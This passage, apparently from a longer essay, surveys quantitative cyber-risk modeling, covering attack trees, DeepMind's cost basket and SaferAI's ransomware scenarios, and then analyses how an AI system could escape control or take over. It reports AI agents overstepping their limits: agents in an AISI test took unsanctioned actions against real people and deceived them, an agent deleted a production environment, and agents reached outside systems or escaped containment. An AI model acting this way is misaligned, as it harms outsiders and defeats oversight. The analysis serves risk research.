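If failed attempts have no consequences for the attacker, the chance is 100%. So the saying fits some attacks much better than others. Someone looking for a flaw in a program can download a copy and experiment on it for months without the defender's knowledge, as Kocher did with a cryptography toolkit. Someone looking for an employee to bribe may not get a second try, because the first employee they approach may call the police.

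Defenders ought to know their own systems better than outsiders do, but they lose this advantage if their documentation is out of date or they overlook a dependency such as XZ.

Attackers don't always search for the best route. A gang that has broken into a hundred companies with the same fraudulent e-mail has little reason to learn bribery, even if a bribe would be cheaper at the next company. Catalogues such as ATT&CK are useful largely because attackers repeat themselves, and ordinary defenses stop many attacks for the same reason. A gang that will settle for any victim may move on to another company when it is blocked, but one that wants a particular company's database has a reason to look for another route.

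The number of attackers matters too. If 100 attackers each have an independent 1% chance of success, there is about a 63% chance that at least one succeeds.

Attackers therefore have the advantage if they can experiment safely, choose among many separate routes and finish before anyone reacts. Defenders have it if most routes share a few steps they can watch, or if a failed attempt exposes the attacker. Time can favor either side. A thief can copy a customer database in minutes, and the company can't undo the leak, so an alarm read days later is no help. But someone falsifying the company's accounts for a whole year has to stay hidden every day. If the company has a 1% chance of noticing on any given day, that person has less than a 3% chance of going unnoticed all year.

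## Modeling attacks in which people use AI

AI can change most of the numbers on an attack tree. If a language model builds the fake login page that a gang would otherwise pay a programmer for, the gang's route gets cheaper. People who couldn't afford any route may now try one, and a gang that used to attack 50 companies a year may manage 100. Researchers call this increase in an attacker's success, speed or reach "uplift".

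AI developers mostly measure something narrower, a model's score on a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks), and take extra precautions if the score passes a threshold. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) points out that such a score is only an input to a risk calculation. If a new model solves 60% of a set of hacking puzzles and its predecessor solved 30%, that alone doesn't show whether customer databases are in more danger. The danger also depends on whether attackers were short of that skill, how many will use the model, and how much damage they do when they succeed. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a review of 210 benchmarks, likewise recommends converting scores into estimates of likelihood and severity.

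Some developers have put numbers in their thresholds, and *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) collects examples. The AI company Magic chose a tenfold cut in the cost of attacks. Meta's framework mentions finding flaws that a team of experts would need a month or more to find. xAI defined a catastrophic event as one that causes more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Magic and Meta describe what a model can do, whereas xAI describes a harm, and connecting the two requires working out the steps in between.

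### Google DeepMind's basket of attacks

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Google DeepMind argue that AI's main danger in this field is a collapse in costs. An expert may need months to find an unknown flaw in a program, so complex attacks have mostly been the work of well-funded groups. If AI does part of that work, more people can attempt them. The researchers propose to track this the way statisticians track inflation, by following the price of a "basket" of typical attacks. They do it in four stages:

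1. Choose the attacks. The researchers examined more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with Google's data on other incidents. They picked seven attack chains, which describe an attack as stages in order, from reconnaissance to the attacker's final aim. The seven include phishing, malware and attacks through unknown flaws.
2. Find the bottlenecks, the stages that cost attackers the most time, effort or skill. The researchers used records of past break-ins and asked experts to estimate the relative cost of each stage.
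3. Test an AI model on tasks that resemble those bottlenecks.
4. Estimate how much cheaper the model makes each attack, and combine the results into a score.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) defines a bottleneck as a stage that takes at least 10% of an attack's total resources. On the original customer database tree, Route A cost $17,000, with $2,000 for the password and $15,000 for the second login factor. Both steps are bottlenecks, though the password only just qualifies. If AI makes getting the password 90% cheaper, Route A still costs $15,200, but a 90% reduction on the second factor brings the total down to $3,500. The password would then account for more than half of the remaining cost, so the list of bottlenecks needs updating as AI improves.

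The researchers tried the method on an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash. They gave it 50 unpublished "capture the flag" challenges, in which the player has to find a piece of text hidden in a computer system. The model could run up to 30 commands per challenge.

| Difficulty | Challenges solved |
|---|---|
| Trivial | 2 of 2 |
| Easy | 4 of 8 |
| Medium | 4 of 28 |
| Hard | 1 of 12 |

The model succeeded most often at avoiding detection (40%) and least often at exploiting software flaws (about 6%). It often mistyped commands or got stuck trying small variations of the same idea. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that AI at the time mainly helped attackers work faster and on a larger scale, without giving them breakthrough abilities.

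The paper also includes a heat map of where AI might cut costs, but these success rates on puzzles don't show how many hours or dollars a gang would save. The fourth stage, which the argument about costs depends on, is therefore the least developed.

The scores are now out of date. On Cybench, a public set of capture-the-flag tasks, GPT-4o solved 12.5% in May 2024, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved about 55% of the tasks it was given in 2025. By the summer of 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had moved beyond puzzles with known answers and found the weakness in HAWK.

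### SaferAI's nine scenarios

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), researchers at SaferAI, an AI risk management organization, tried to calculate the harm in dollars. They combined types of attacker, target and method, and kept combinations that were realistic, common in the past, different from each other and likely to benefit from AI. The table uses RAND's attacker levels, and its last column compares the estimated yearly harm without AI to the harm with the AI of October 2025.

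| Scenario | Attacker | Harm with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing a small firm, then altering its invoices | OC1 | higher (largest rise) |
| Stealing data with bought passwords | OC2 | higher |
| Phishing for logins to sell to other criminals | OC2 | higher |
| Flooding a company's website with traffic | OC3 | higher |
| Ransomware against a small or medium-sized company | OC3 | higher |
| Ransomware against a large company | OC3 | lower |
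| Sabotaging a regional power company | OC4 | higher |
| Sabotaging a large power company | OC4 | higher |
| Spying on a weapons manufacturer | OC5 | lower |

For each scenario, the researchers calculate

yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × harm per success

They considered attack trees for the third factor but decided against them because a tree describes one network, and they wanted an average over thousands of victims. They also had little data on individual networks, and experts would have had to estimate far too many leaves. Instead, they went through the 14 tactics in ATT&CK and kept the ones that an attack requires. Each scenario is therefore close to a single large AND node. Some steps can have alternative techniques beneath them, but the attacker can't switch to a different route.

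### A ransomware attack in numbers

The study works through the scenario with the smaller company in detail. A gang of about ten people gets in through a flaw in software that the company exposes to the internet. The gang copies the company's data, encrypts the originals, and demands a ransom to restore the files and keep the copies secret. The researchers treat reconnaissance and preparation as certain to succeed, which leaves nine steps:

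| Step | Chance without AI | Chance with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Get in | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Run malicious code | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| Gain administrator rights | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Explore the network | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Spread to other machines | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Collect data | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Stay in contact with the malware | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Copy the data out | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Encrypt the files | 0.80 | 0.82 |
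| All nine | 0.064 | 0.103 |

Without AI, the study assumes 10 such gangs, each making 200 attempts a year, and about $0.8 million of harm per success. The yearly harm is

10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million

Each of these inputs comes from a chain of rough estimates. To get the number of gangs, the researchers started with about 700 groups that rent ransomware from its makers. They assumed that 200 of these were the right size, that 40% of those attacked smaller companies, that 40% of those in turn both stole and encrypted data, and that 29% of that last group got in through software flaws. That left about nine, which they rounded to 10, with a plausible range of 1 to 40. Three methods of estimating the number of attempts gave 150, 350 and 400, and the researchers settled on 200.

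The column with AI uses the study's most likely values for attackers who have the AI of October 2025. (The researchers did not ask for new estimates of steps that already worked at least 85% of the time, so those stay the same.) They also expected slightly more gangs, attempts and harm per success:

12 × 215 × 0.103 × $0.9 million ≈ $239 million

No single step becomes even a quarter more likely to succeed, yet the total harm more than doubles.

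The researchers warn that multiplying most likely values like this is statistically unsound, because the estimates are uncertain and often lopsided. Instead, they use a Monte Carlo simulation, which picks one of the estimators at random, draws a value for each factor from that estimator's range, and multiplies the values, repeating the process 100,000 times. With the AI of October 2025, 90% of the results for this scenario lie between $9 million and $1.75 billion a year. With an AI that could solve every test task in the study, they lie between $30 million and $2.9 billion. The second range is higher, but the two overlap almost entirely.

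### Nine experts and five invented ones

The estimates with AI depend on two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. The researchers ranked Cybench tasks by how long the fastest human team had needed to solve them. BountyBench contains real software flaws that companies had paid people to report. Each expert imagined an AI that could solve every task up to a certain difficulty, then estimated each factor for attackers who had that AI.

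The researchers used a Delphi process, in which experts make estimates separately, discuss them as a group and then revise them. They invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine accepted. Each expert had to give 50 estimates per scenario, with ranges and reasons, so the nine worked only on ransomware against the smaller company. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five invented specialists, such as a malware analyst and a network defender. One human expert checked the results for implausible values.

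Claude also made estimates for the ransomware scenario, so the researchers could compare them with the human experts' estimates. Claude's estimates of the chance that a step succeeds were within 6% of the experts' on average and never more than 15% away. But its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the cost of an attack, were up to 70% lower. Because the factors multiply, the experts' estimate of the rise in total harm could be more than ten times Claude's.

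Nobody knows which is closer to the truth. One human expert's figure for attackers with AI was a third of the baseline figure for attackers without it, apparently because the expert had overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer at every level of difficulty. Claude sometimes estimated less harm from a more capable AI, although that AI could do everything the weaker one could. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) develops a framework for testing such simulated panels, which SaferAI's method will need if it is to cover more scenarios.

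The two scenarios in which AI seemed to reduce harm probably say more about the method than about attackers. Claude's explanations did mention that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. But Claude also tended to give narrower and more even ranges than the baseline had, and this lowers the average by itself. For quantities, the study calculates the average as

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

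If the most likely number of gangs is 10 and the limits are 1 and 40, the average is 13.5. If an estimator keeps the 10 but narrows the limits to 8 and 12, the average drops to 10. The estimated harm falls by about a quarter, although the estimator never suggested that AI would reduce the number of gangs.

Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They think the models are more useful for comparisons, such as which steps AI helps with most. In the models, AI helped most with getting in, running malicious code and doing the final damage, though this varied widely between scenarios. Neither weak nor strong attackers consistently gained more from AI.

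### What a benchmark score can stand for

Some of the estimates are only weakly linked to the benchmarks. Neither benchmark tests negotiation, so the study uses Cybench, which includes cryptography puzzles, as evidence of how well an AI would help a gang extract a ransom. Several of the human experts doubted that they could draw any conclusion about ransom payments from Cybench.

Models also don't solve tasks in order of difficulty. The best BountyBench result the researchers had was for an OpenAI model that had found five flaws, ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st out of 47. To turn this into one level of difficulty, they added the ranks, which gives 113. They then looked for the longest run of tasks from the bottom of the list with a sum no higher than that:

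1 + 2 + … + 14 = 105

They therefore treated the model as able to solve tasks 1 to 14, although it had solved only two of those. It had also solved three much harder tasks, which may matter most to an attacker, since a single serious flaw can be enough to get in.

### Representative attacks and connected steps

Both teams deliberately chose attacks that AI was likely to make easier. That is sensible for finding danger, but it means "seven out of nine" does not measure how many kinds of cyberattack AI makes worse. Adding up the nine scenarios would not give the total harm either, because they cover only some attacks and each is narrowly defined. Google DeepMind's seven attack types come from a larger record, but several are single steps in an attack. Phishing, for example, gets an attacker a password or a first infected computer, and the harm depends on what happens next.

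Treating connected steps as independent can make the estimated chance of success much too low, as the example of careless and careful administrators showed. Touzet and colleagues find that published estimates of AI risk tend to neglect such connections. SaferAI's study accounts for some of them. Experts estimate each step assuming the previous one has worked, and all their estimates assume the same level of AI, so an AI that is good at one step can also be good at the next.

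This works only if the experts picture the victims that are left. A company where intruders already have administrator rights is probably worse defended than average, so the intruders should find it easier to spread to its other machines. But the baseline figures come partly from general statistics about small companies, such as how many keep a backup disconnected from the internet. An expert who starts from those figures and doesn't adjust them enough will underestimate the attack.

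Testing steps separately can lead to the opposite mistake. A model that solves one challenge about getting in and another about avoiding detection may still fail to do both in a single attack. Gemini's mistyped commands were a particular problem in tasks with many steps.

### Routes that no human has used

Neither method is designed to find a new kind of attack. A price index can't include a product that nobody has sold yet, and SaferAI's formula doesn't work for an attack that has never happened. The study's example is amateur hackers attacking a uranium processing plant. Without AI, the number of such attackers is zero, and any multiple of zero is zero, so an analyst has to invent a number for attackers with AI. Murray and colleagues say that attacks nobody has thought of require a different approach.

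This matters more as AI gets better at finding new methods. Nobody could have predicted the HAWK attack by measuring how fast AI performed the known steps.

Leaving out attack routes makes the estimated harm too low, but other omissions make it too high. SaferAI's study assumes that attackers can use everything an AI is capable of, regardless of its developer's safeguards. If only half of the attackers could get around those safeguards, the extra harm from AI would be roughly half as large. The study also leaves out new defenses, including ones that use AI. Nobody has measured how far the overestimates and underestimates cancel out.

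*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) applies a similar calculation to stronger AI, at the level of Claude Mythos Preview. It starts from the number of attacks without AI and adds a fraction for the extra attacks that AI makes possible:

extra harm = extra fraction × attacks without AI × chance of success with AI × harm per success

The analysis relies on assumptions rather than measurements of how much AI helps each tier of attacker. For the three lower tiers, it assumes that AI leads to more attacks and makes them more likely to succeed. For the top two, which include states, it assumes little benefit, because their operations depend on rare access to the target and on staying hidden for a long time.

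According to the analysis, the number of attacks may also come to depend on what AI can do instead of how many attackers there are. In SaferAI's ransomware scenario, 10 gangs make 2,000 attempts a year, so a 50% increase would add 1,000. But if AI agents can carry out whole attacks, one gang can run as many as it can pay for, and 2,000 is no longer a useful starting point.

### Checking the estimates against reality

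SaferAI's researchers checked their baseline against one outside figure. Their ransomware scenario has ten gangs with about 100 members in total. Each gang collects about $2.1 million in ransoms a year, or some $20 million for all ten. The researchers estimated that about 3,000 people worldwide do this kind of work. If they all collected the same amount per person, ransoms would total about $600 million a year. The actual total for 2024 was $813 million.

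That is reassuringly close, but ransoms make up only a fifth of the harm in the scenario, and most of the harm is the cost of recovering from the attack. The comparison also doesn't test the effect of AI, which is the purpose of the study. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) still lists validation as an unsolved problem.

In principle, the forecasts can be shown to be wrong. Murray and colleagues suggest in their methodology paper that if a model predicts ten times as much damage and yearly figures show no increase, analysts should review the model. A smaller effect would be hard to detect. One of the surveys behind the ransomware scenario found that the average ransom payment had risen 2.6-fold in a year, and a later edition found that it had fallen by half. Swings of that size could easily hide the estimated effect of AI in that scenario, which is a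 little more than a doubling.

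## Judging scenarios in which an AI system is the adversary

In SaferAI's scenarios, people choose the victim and AI helps them with some of the steps. In other scenarios, the attacker is an AI system that pursues an aim its developers did not intend and keeps them from stopping it. An analyst can draw an attack tree for these scenarios too, but can't look up what earlier attackers of the same kind did or what resources this one would have.

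### Two meanings of "threat model"

In a threat model, a security engineer assumes limits on what the attacker can do. The model might describe a team of hackers who know one unpublished software flaw and have a helper inside the company who lacks administrator rights. The engineer then tries to stop every attack such a team could carry out, including those nobody has written down.

In AI safety, "threat model" more often means a story of how harm comes about. A full threat model explains how developers come to build a very capable system and how that system causes a catastrophe.

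The difference matters when someone refutes a threat model. Showing that hackers of the assumed kind can't break in rules out every path they could take, but showing that one story about AI can't happen leaves the other stories possible. A reader used to the security meaning could easily take a few refuted stories as evidence that a system is safe.

*Signals in the Noise* uses a standard method for profiling hackers to profile AI agents as attackers. One profile is an agent that escapes its environment and gathers resources for itself, which would take abilities that current systems have not fully shown. The other is an agent that an institution deploys on purpose and that goes beyond what its operators intended, which takes no new abilities. In December 2025, a coding agent at Amazon Web Services that had a routine bug to fix deleted and rebuilt the whole production environment, causing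 a 13-hour outage. The outage can be explained without assuming that the agent was hostile.

### A fault tree for superintelligence

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe for Risk and Decision Analysis*, drew a fault tree for the most extreme story. At the root, a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more intelligent than humans in all respects, causes a global catastrophe. Six conditions must all hold:

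1. An AI can, in principle, improve itself until it is superintelligent.
2. People build a "seed AI" that can start this process.
3. Containment fails, so the AI gains enough of an advantage to dominate the world.
4. Human attempts to give the AI safe goals fail.
5. The AI does not make its own goals safe.
6. Nothing deters the AI from acting on its goals.

The first three conditions give the AI its power, and the other three lead it to use that power harmfully. Preventing any one of the six would prevent this kind of catastrophe. Barrett and Baum break down only conditions 2, 3 and 4.

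People could build a seed AI by designing something new, by copying a human brain in software, or in some other way. Copying a brain is an AND node because someone has to scan the brain, turn the scan into a digital model, and run the model. One possible new design is an AI that is worse than humans at most things but very good at programming and AI research.

Containment consists of limits on how far the AI can improve itself and barriers around it once it is superintelligent. The paper joins the failures of these two parts with "or" in one sentence and with "and" in the next. If each part has an independent 50% chance of failing, the chance that containment fails is 75% with "or" and 25% with "and". "And" fits the scenario better, because a superintelligence that stays behind its barriers has not gained an advantage.

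Barrett and Baum were least sure about condition 4, and they modeled it in two ways. One version sorts failures by the approach people took, by what went wrong, and by whether it went wrong before or during the AI's self-improvement. That makes 3 × 5 × 2 = 30 leaves. The other version lists safety measures, and two of its nodes carry the label "AND/OR?" because nobody knew which was right. One of these nodes covers four kinds of measure that developers could build in beforehand, such as safe goals and goals that stay the same while the AI changes itself. If any one of the four is enough for safety, all four have to fail. If the AI needs all four, a single failure is enough. With a 50% chance of failure for each, independently, the chance that this part of the protection fails is

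- AND: 0.5⁴ ≈ 0.06
- OR: 1 − 0.5⁴ ≈ 0.94

Two experts could therefore agree on every leaf and still differ by a factor of 15.

Barrett and Baum gave no probabilities. Many of the values were highly uncertain, and estimating them rigorously would have taken far more research. They wanted later work to add numbers, and suggested giving each reading of an "AND/OR?" node its own probability.

Barrett and Baum's tree has "other" branches at several nodes, which most attack trees lack. But its root is too narrow to include harm that builds up gradually from many less capable systems. They also assume, for the sake of the analysis, that people losing control of their future is not in itself a catastrophe. For someone who thinks it is, the first three conditions are enough for a catastrophe.

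### Which leaves people can test

Researchers can test how well existing models do AI research, which bears on condition 2, and whether they can get out of a restricted environment or past a monitor, which bears on condition 3. A model that fails these tests can't carry out those steps yet, provided the testers tried hard enough to bring out its abilities, but a later model might be able to.

Goals are harder to test than capabilities. A capability test shows what a model can do, but a test for condition 4 has to show what it will do when it has the chance. *Investigating models for misalignment*, from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests leading models, calls this a significantly harder scientific problem. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues checked whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding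 assistants in an AI company. They confirmed no cases of sabotage, but two of the models often refused to take part in some of the work, and a refusal reveals little about how a model would behave if it accepted.

Nobody can test conditions 5 and 6 directly without a superintelligence. Evidence about condition 1 accumulates as AI improves, but it can't settle whether that condition holds before someone builds a superintelligence.

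### Steps observed in 2026

In July 2026, AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of those runs took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations outside the test. In the most serious case, an agent tried to deceive people to complete its task, without being told to. AISI writes that goal-directed deception of this kind had until recently "been largely theoretical." AISI found no resulting harm, but in several cases an alert person prevented it, not a technical barrier.

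Nine of the ten runs were among the 43 with Claude Mythos 5, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also reports. That is about one in five of that model's runs, under unusual conditions. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some of the developers' safeguards. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it couldn't succeed within the rules, though agents also overstepped when they could have succeeded without doing so. None of the agents tried to break out of the test environment.

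The agents may also have thought the people were part of the simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the test to investigate this. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. But it also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results. A mistaken belief that nobody was real is therefore at best part of the explanation.

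Scientific American quotes Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who distinguishes the OpenAI incident, in which agents found a way out of containment, from earlier incidents at Anthropic and Meta, in which tests were connected to the internet by accident. Martin thinks the common failure was that nobody was monitoring the tests.

On Barrett and Baum's tree, these incidents belong under containment and safe goals. Analysts once had to argue that an AI system might leave a restricted environment or deceive people to complete a task, and they can now cite cases. The incidents barely change the rest of the tree. None of these systems was superintelligent, and ordinary caution stopped the worst attempt. If a leaf's probability rises from 0.3 to 0.9, the product under its AND node triples, but it stays tiny if another leaf's probability is close to zero.

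### The demand for a concrete path

Some people won't accept that AI could cause a catastrophe until someone describes how, step by step. Their demand often improves the discussion. Suppose someone warns that an AI agent could copy itself out of a company and keep running elsewhere. The agent would need access to its own weights, a way to send a very large file unnoticed, suitable computers to run on, and money to pay for them. Engineers can check each of these. If the company's network blocks transfers of that size unless two people approve them, the path fails as described, and anyone who still believes the agent could escape that way has to explain how it would get around the block.

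Spelling out the steps of a scenario can also reveal a step that many attack paths share. Defenders can then monitor that step, which they couldn't do if warned only that AI will "take over". *Signals in the Noise* argues that nearly all of the most capable models run on a few cloud providers' computers, so those providers' network traffic is the best place to look for an escaped agent. An agent on private hardware would leave fewer traces.

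The usual reply comes from computer security. *AI safety mindset*, an article on Arbital, a website that explains ideas about AI alignment, says that amateurs who invent their own codes go wrong by picturing an attacker who looks at the scrambled text and gives up. Philip Zimmermann, who later created PGP, devised a code in college that he thought even governments couldn't crack, and years afterward found it in textbooks as an easy code-breaking exercise. An AI more capable than the analysts might see through their defenses just as easily. If so, their failure to name a way past those defenses is weak evidence that none exists. Few people in 1995 could have named timing attacks, even though the attackers there were human.

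The comparison isn't exact, as Arbital acknowledges, because a well-designed AI would not be an adversary. But both cases involve a thorough search for ways to reach a goal. The article illustrates the security mindset with AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical design for an agent that maximizes a reward signal. Hutter imagined that the programmers would control the signal and use it to train the agent. Nick Hay, one of Hutter's students, pointed out that the agent could get more reward by seizing control of the signal. AIXI is a mathematical definition (no real computer could run it), so people could check Hay's argument against the definition instead of debating what Hutter had meant.

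The reply is a reason to give an empty search little weight, but not a reason to think a path exists. Suppose analysts have only a 10% chance of finding a path if one exists. After they search and find nothing, someone who thought a path was 50% likely should lower that to 47%, and someone who thought it was 2% likely should lower that to 1.8%. Neither estimate moves much, so the two people still disagree for the same reasons as before.

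One possible reason to start with a high estimate is that more capable players usually win. A beginner can expect to lose to a chess grandmaster without being able to name the winning moves. But that prediction rests on a long record of games and on both players starting with the same pieces. A grandmaster with only a king and a pawn would usually lose. There is no record of contests between humanity and a superintelligence, and an AI starts with whatever access people have given it. So evidence about that access, and about how much greater ability can make up for limited access, matters even if nobody can name the path the AI would take.

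### What would count against the claim

The reply that a model is hiding its intentions can also protect a claim of danger from all evidence. Misbehavior in a test seems to confirm the danger, and a worried observer can give this reply when the model behaves well, but the two results can't both support the danger.

Suppose there is a 30% chance that a model is inclined to deceive its developers. A deceptive model would hide this and pass the test 90% of the time, and an honest one would pass 99% of the time. After a pass, the chance that the model is deceptive is

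(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.99) ≈ 0.28

and after a failure it is

(0.3 × 0.1) / (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.01) ≈ 0.81

A pass is weak evidence of honesty, but anyone who thinks it counts for nothing has to accept that a failure counts for nothing too.

Herley's complaint about passwords also applies here. The claim that "a sufficiently capable AI would find a way" can't be proven wrong, because any AI that failed would be judged not capable enough. The claim becomes testable if it sets limits, as a security threat model does. For example, a company can test whether a particular model with an ordinary employee's access could switch off the company's logs within a week without anyone noticing.

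Claims about future AI systems need to include predictions about earlier ones. Someone who expects containment to fail might predict that each new generation of models will come closer to escaping in containment tests, or that monitors will catch a smaller share of the models' unsanctioned actions. If the opposite happened over several generations, that person should become less worried.

Critics should also say in advance how much detail would persuade them. Otherwise they can always ask for one more step. Every added detail makes a scenario less likely to come true exactly as written, so a detailed scenario is almost certainly wrong somewhere. An error matters only if the outcome depends on the wrong detail. If an AI agent in a scenario pays for its computers with stolen money and someone shows that the theft wouldn't work, the agent may still be able to earn the money.

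### The arithmetic of steps and routes

Ten steps that each have a 90% chance of working sound like a reliable plan. If they are independent, the chance that all ten work is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

Suppose an AI's attack requires ten steps, each with a 0.9 chance of success. If one underlying cause decides all ten, such as whether the AI is more capable than its monitors, the chance that the whole attack succeeds is also 0.9. If each step fails in a different tenth of the possible situations, the chance is zero. The ten figures alone are therefore consistent with any answer from 0 to 0.9.

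Alternative routes have the same problem. Suppose an AI system could escape control in three ways, each with a 20% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is

- 0.2 if all three work in exactly the same circumstances
- 1 − 0.8³ ≈ 0.49 if they are independent
- 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.6 if no two could ever both work

The low figure may be closer to the truth if every route depends on the same condition. In Barrett and Baum's tree, no kind of seed AI leads to catastrophe unless the other five conditions also hold, however many kinds people might build.

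Jackson and colleagues, who brought together 22 experts for a workshop on AI risk modeling, report that the usual assumption that the quantities in a risk model are independent is rarely justified. But the number of possible connections grows quickly, from 10 pairs among five quantities to 45 among ten. Each connection needs its own estimate, and these estimates can be so uncertain that a model that includes them is no better than one that assumes independence.

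### The multiple stage fallacy

In August 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination for president. Silver gave Trump at most a 50% chance of passing each stage, and so about a 2% chance overall. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets gave him a 75% chance of winning the nomination.

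Yudkowsky, in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, used this forecast as an example of a general error. Eliezer Yudkowsky is a prominent writer on the dangers of advanced AI, and people often argue against those dangers by listing everything that would have to go wrong. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* sets out the charge in detail:

- People estimate each stage by itself, when they should suppose that all the earlier stages have already happened.
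- Even people who know this don't change their minds enough, because imagining a surprise affects them less than seeing one.
- They overlook ways of skipping a stage.
- They prefer moderate probabilities, so enough stages will make anything look unlikely.
- A skeptic is tempted to add more stages.

As with the careless and careful administrators, estimating each stage by itself can go badly wrong. Suppose an AI system needs six steps to escape control. There is a 30% chance that it is far more capable than its monitors, in which case each step works with probability 0.95. Otherwise each works with probability 0.3. The average for a single step is about 0.5, and multiplying six of these averages gives 0.015. The true chance is

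0.3 × 0.95⁶ + 0.7 × 0.3⁶ ≈ 0.22

which is 15 times as high. Someone who has watched four steps succeed should be almost certain that this is the capable kind of system, and should give the fifth step a 94% chance instead of 50%.

But this is an argument for better estimates, since the multiplication itself is sound. For any four events,

P(A and B and C and D) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) × P(D given A, B and C)

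Yudkowsky's recommendation to give up the method altogether seems too strong. The blogger jefftk, in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, accepts that people can misuse it. Yudkowsky's worst example was jefftk's calculation of whether cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work. One surprising election also doesn't prove much about a method. Arbital concedes that a low forecast in August 2015 may have been reasonable, and objects mainly to what Silver's figures implied about the later stages.

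Anyone using the method on an AI scenario can guard against the error by estimating the last step first, assuming all the others have succeeded. They can check that each step is necessary, and combine steps to see whether the answer changes. They can also apply the same calculation to the opposite outcome. If people stay in control of AI only when ten safeguards all work, and each has a 90% chance of working, multiplying gives a 35% chance of staying in control. Someone who accepts one calculation but not the other should be able to explain why.

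Lists of routes can mislead in the other direction, as the forum post *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* warns. If ten independent routes each have a 20% chance of working, there is an 89% chance that at least one works. A writer can therefore make a catastrophe look nearly certain by splitting one route into several similar ones and treating them as independent.

### What security takes for granted

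Unlike the safe in Schneier's attack tree, an AI system can change while the analyst is drawing the tree. The company may replace the model every few months and give the new one different tools. The AI is also both the possible attacker and part of the system. For example, a coding agent appears on a data flow diagram as a process inside the trust boundary, and it may write some of the tests that are supposed to catch its mistakes.

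RAND's attacker profiles limit the people, time and money available to each operation. An analyst could try to set similar limits for an AI system, based on how many copies can run at once and the computers available to them, but nobody knows how skilled the next model will be. The analyst also has to estimate whether the AI system will act as an adversary at all, whereas a bank can assume that thieves exist.

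Finally, there is very little history to learn from. *Signals in the Noise* dates from June 2026, and its methods for detecting a loss of control were untested because nobody had confirmed a case. The AISI incident the next month fell short of a full loss of control, since staff stopped the agents within about an hour of the alarm. Records of smaller incidents are growing, but they are hard to turn into probabilities. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the company's models gained unauthorized access to outside systems during tests. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the cases. After the fourth turned up, the company searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. That search flagged only 9.2 million transcripts for closer review, mostly because they showed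 signs of internet access. In the rest, the model may never have had the chance to reach an outside system, so four in 481 million would be a misleading rate.

### Disagreements over attack chains

The experts at the workshop doubted that one representative attack chain could stand for a year of attacks, let alone several years, because attackers and defenders keep changing their tactics. They also thought many current estimates are effectively lower bounds, since analysts model only a few of the possible scenarios. A lower bound can help compare defenses, but it can't show that a system is safe. Some estimates, such as SaferAI's, may not even be lower bounds, because they also leave out safeguards that would reduce the harm.

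Many participants suspected that more detail would create false precision where data are scarce. They preferred to build several models on different assumptions and compare the results. If all the models rank one defense above another, a company can act on that ranking even if their estimates of total harm differ widely. This works only if the models don't share a mistake.

Checking any of these models is harder still. Insurers can compare a flood model with records of floods, but the catastrophes that AI risk models describe have not happened. Researchers can test parts of a model, for example by measuring how much AI helps novice hackers with one step. When language models are used as simulated experts, their estimates of the danger from AI may become less trustworthy as they get better at recognizing when someone is evaluating them.

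Jackson and colleagues describe an alternative by Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues, who adapted the nuclear industry's risk methods. Their framework starts from a classification of what an AI system can do, what it knows, what its surroundings allow it to do, and which parts of society it could affect. For each entry, the analyst considers what harm could follow if the system is good at something and if it is bad at it. The analyst then works forward from the system's features to possible harms, and backward from harms to the features that would make them possible. The findings go into a report card with broad levels of risk and the assumptions behind them.

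This resembles going through a diagram with STRIDE. It makes the analyst consider dangers that don't appear in any popular story, but it can miss any that the classification leaves out. Jackson and colleagues call the method robust and defensible, but Wisakanto is one of them, and they report no test of how many dangers it finds.

### Losing control without a break-in

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, set aside fault trees and attack chains. They argue that a fault tree traces an accident to parts that failed, whereas people could gradually lose control of an AI system while every part works as designed. They also think SaferAI's approach fails at every stage when applied to loss of control, because there is no equivalent of ATT&CK, no past catastrophe from which to estimate a starting rate, and no mature test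 of whether a model will misbehave.

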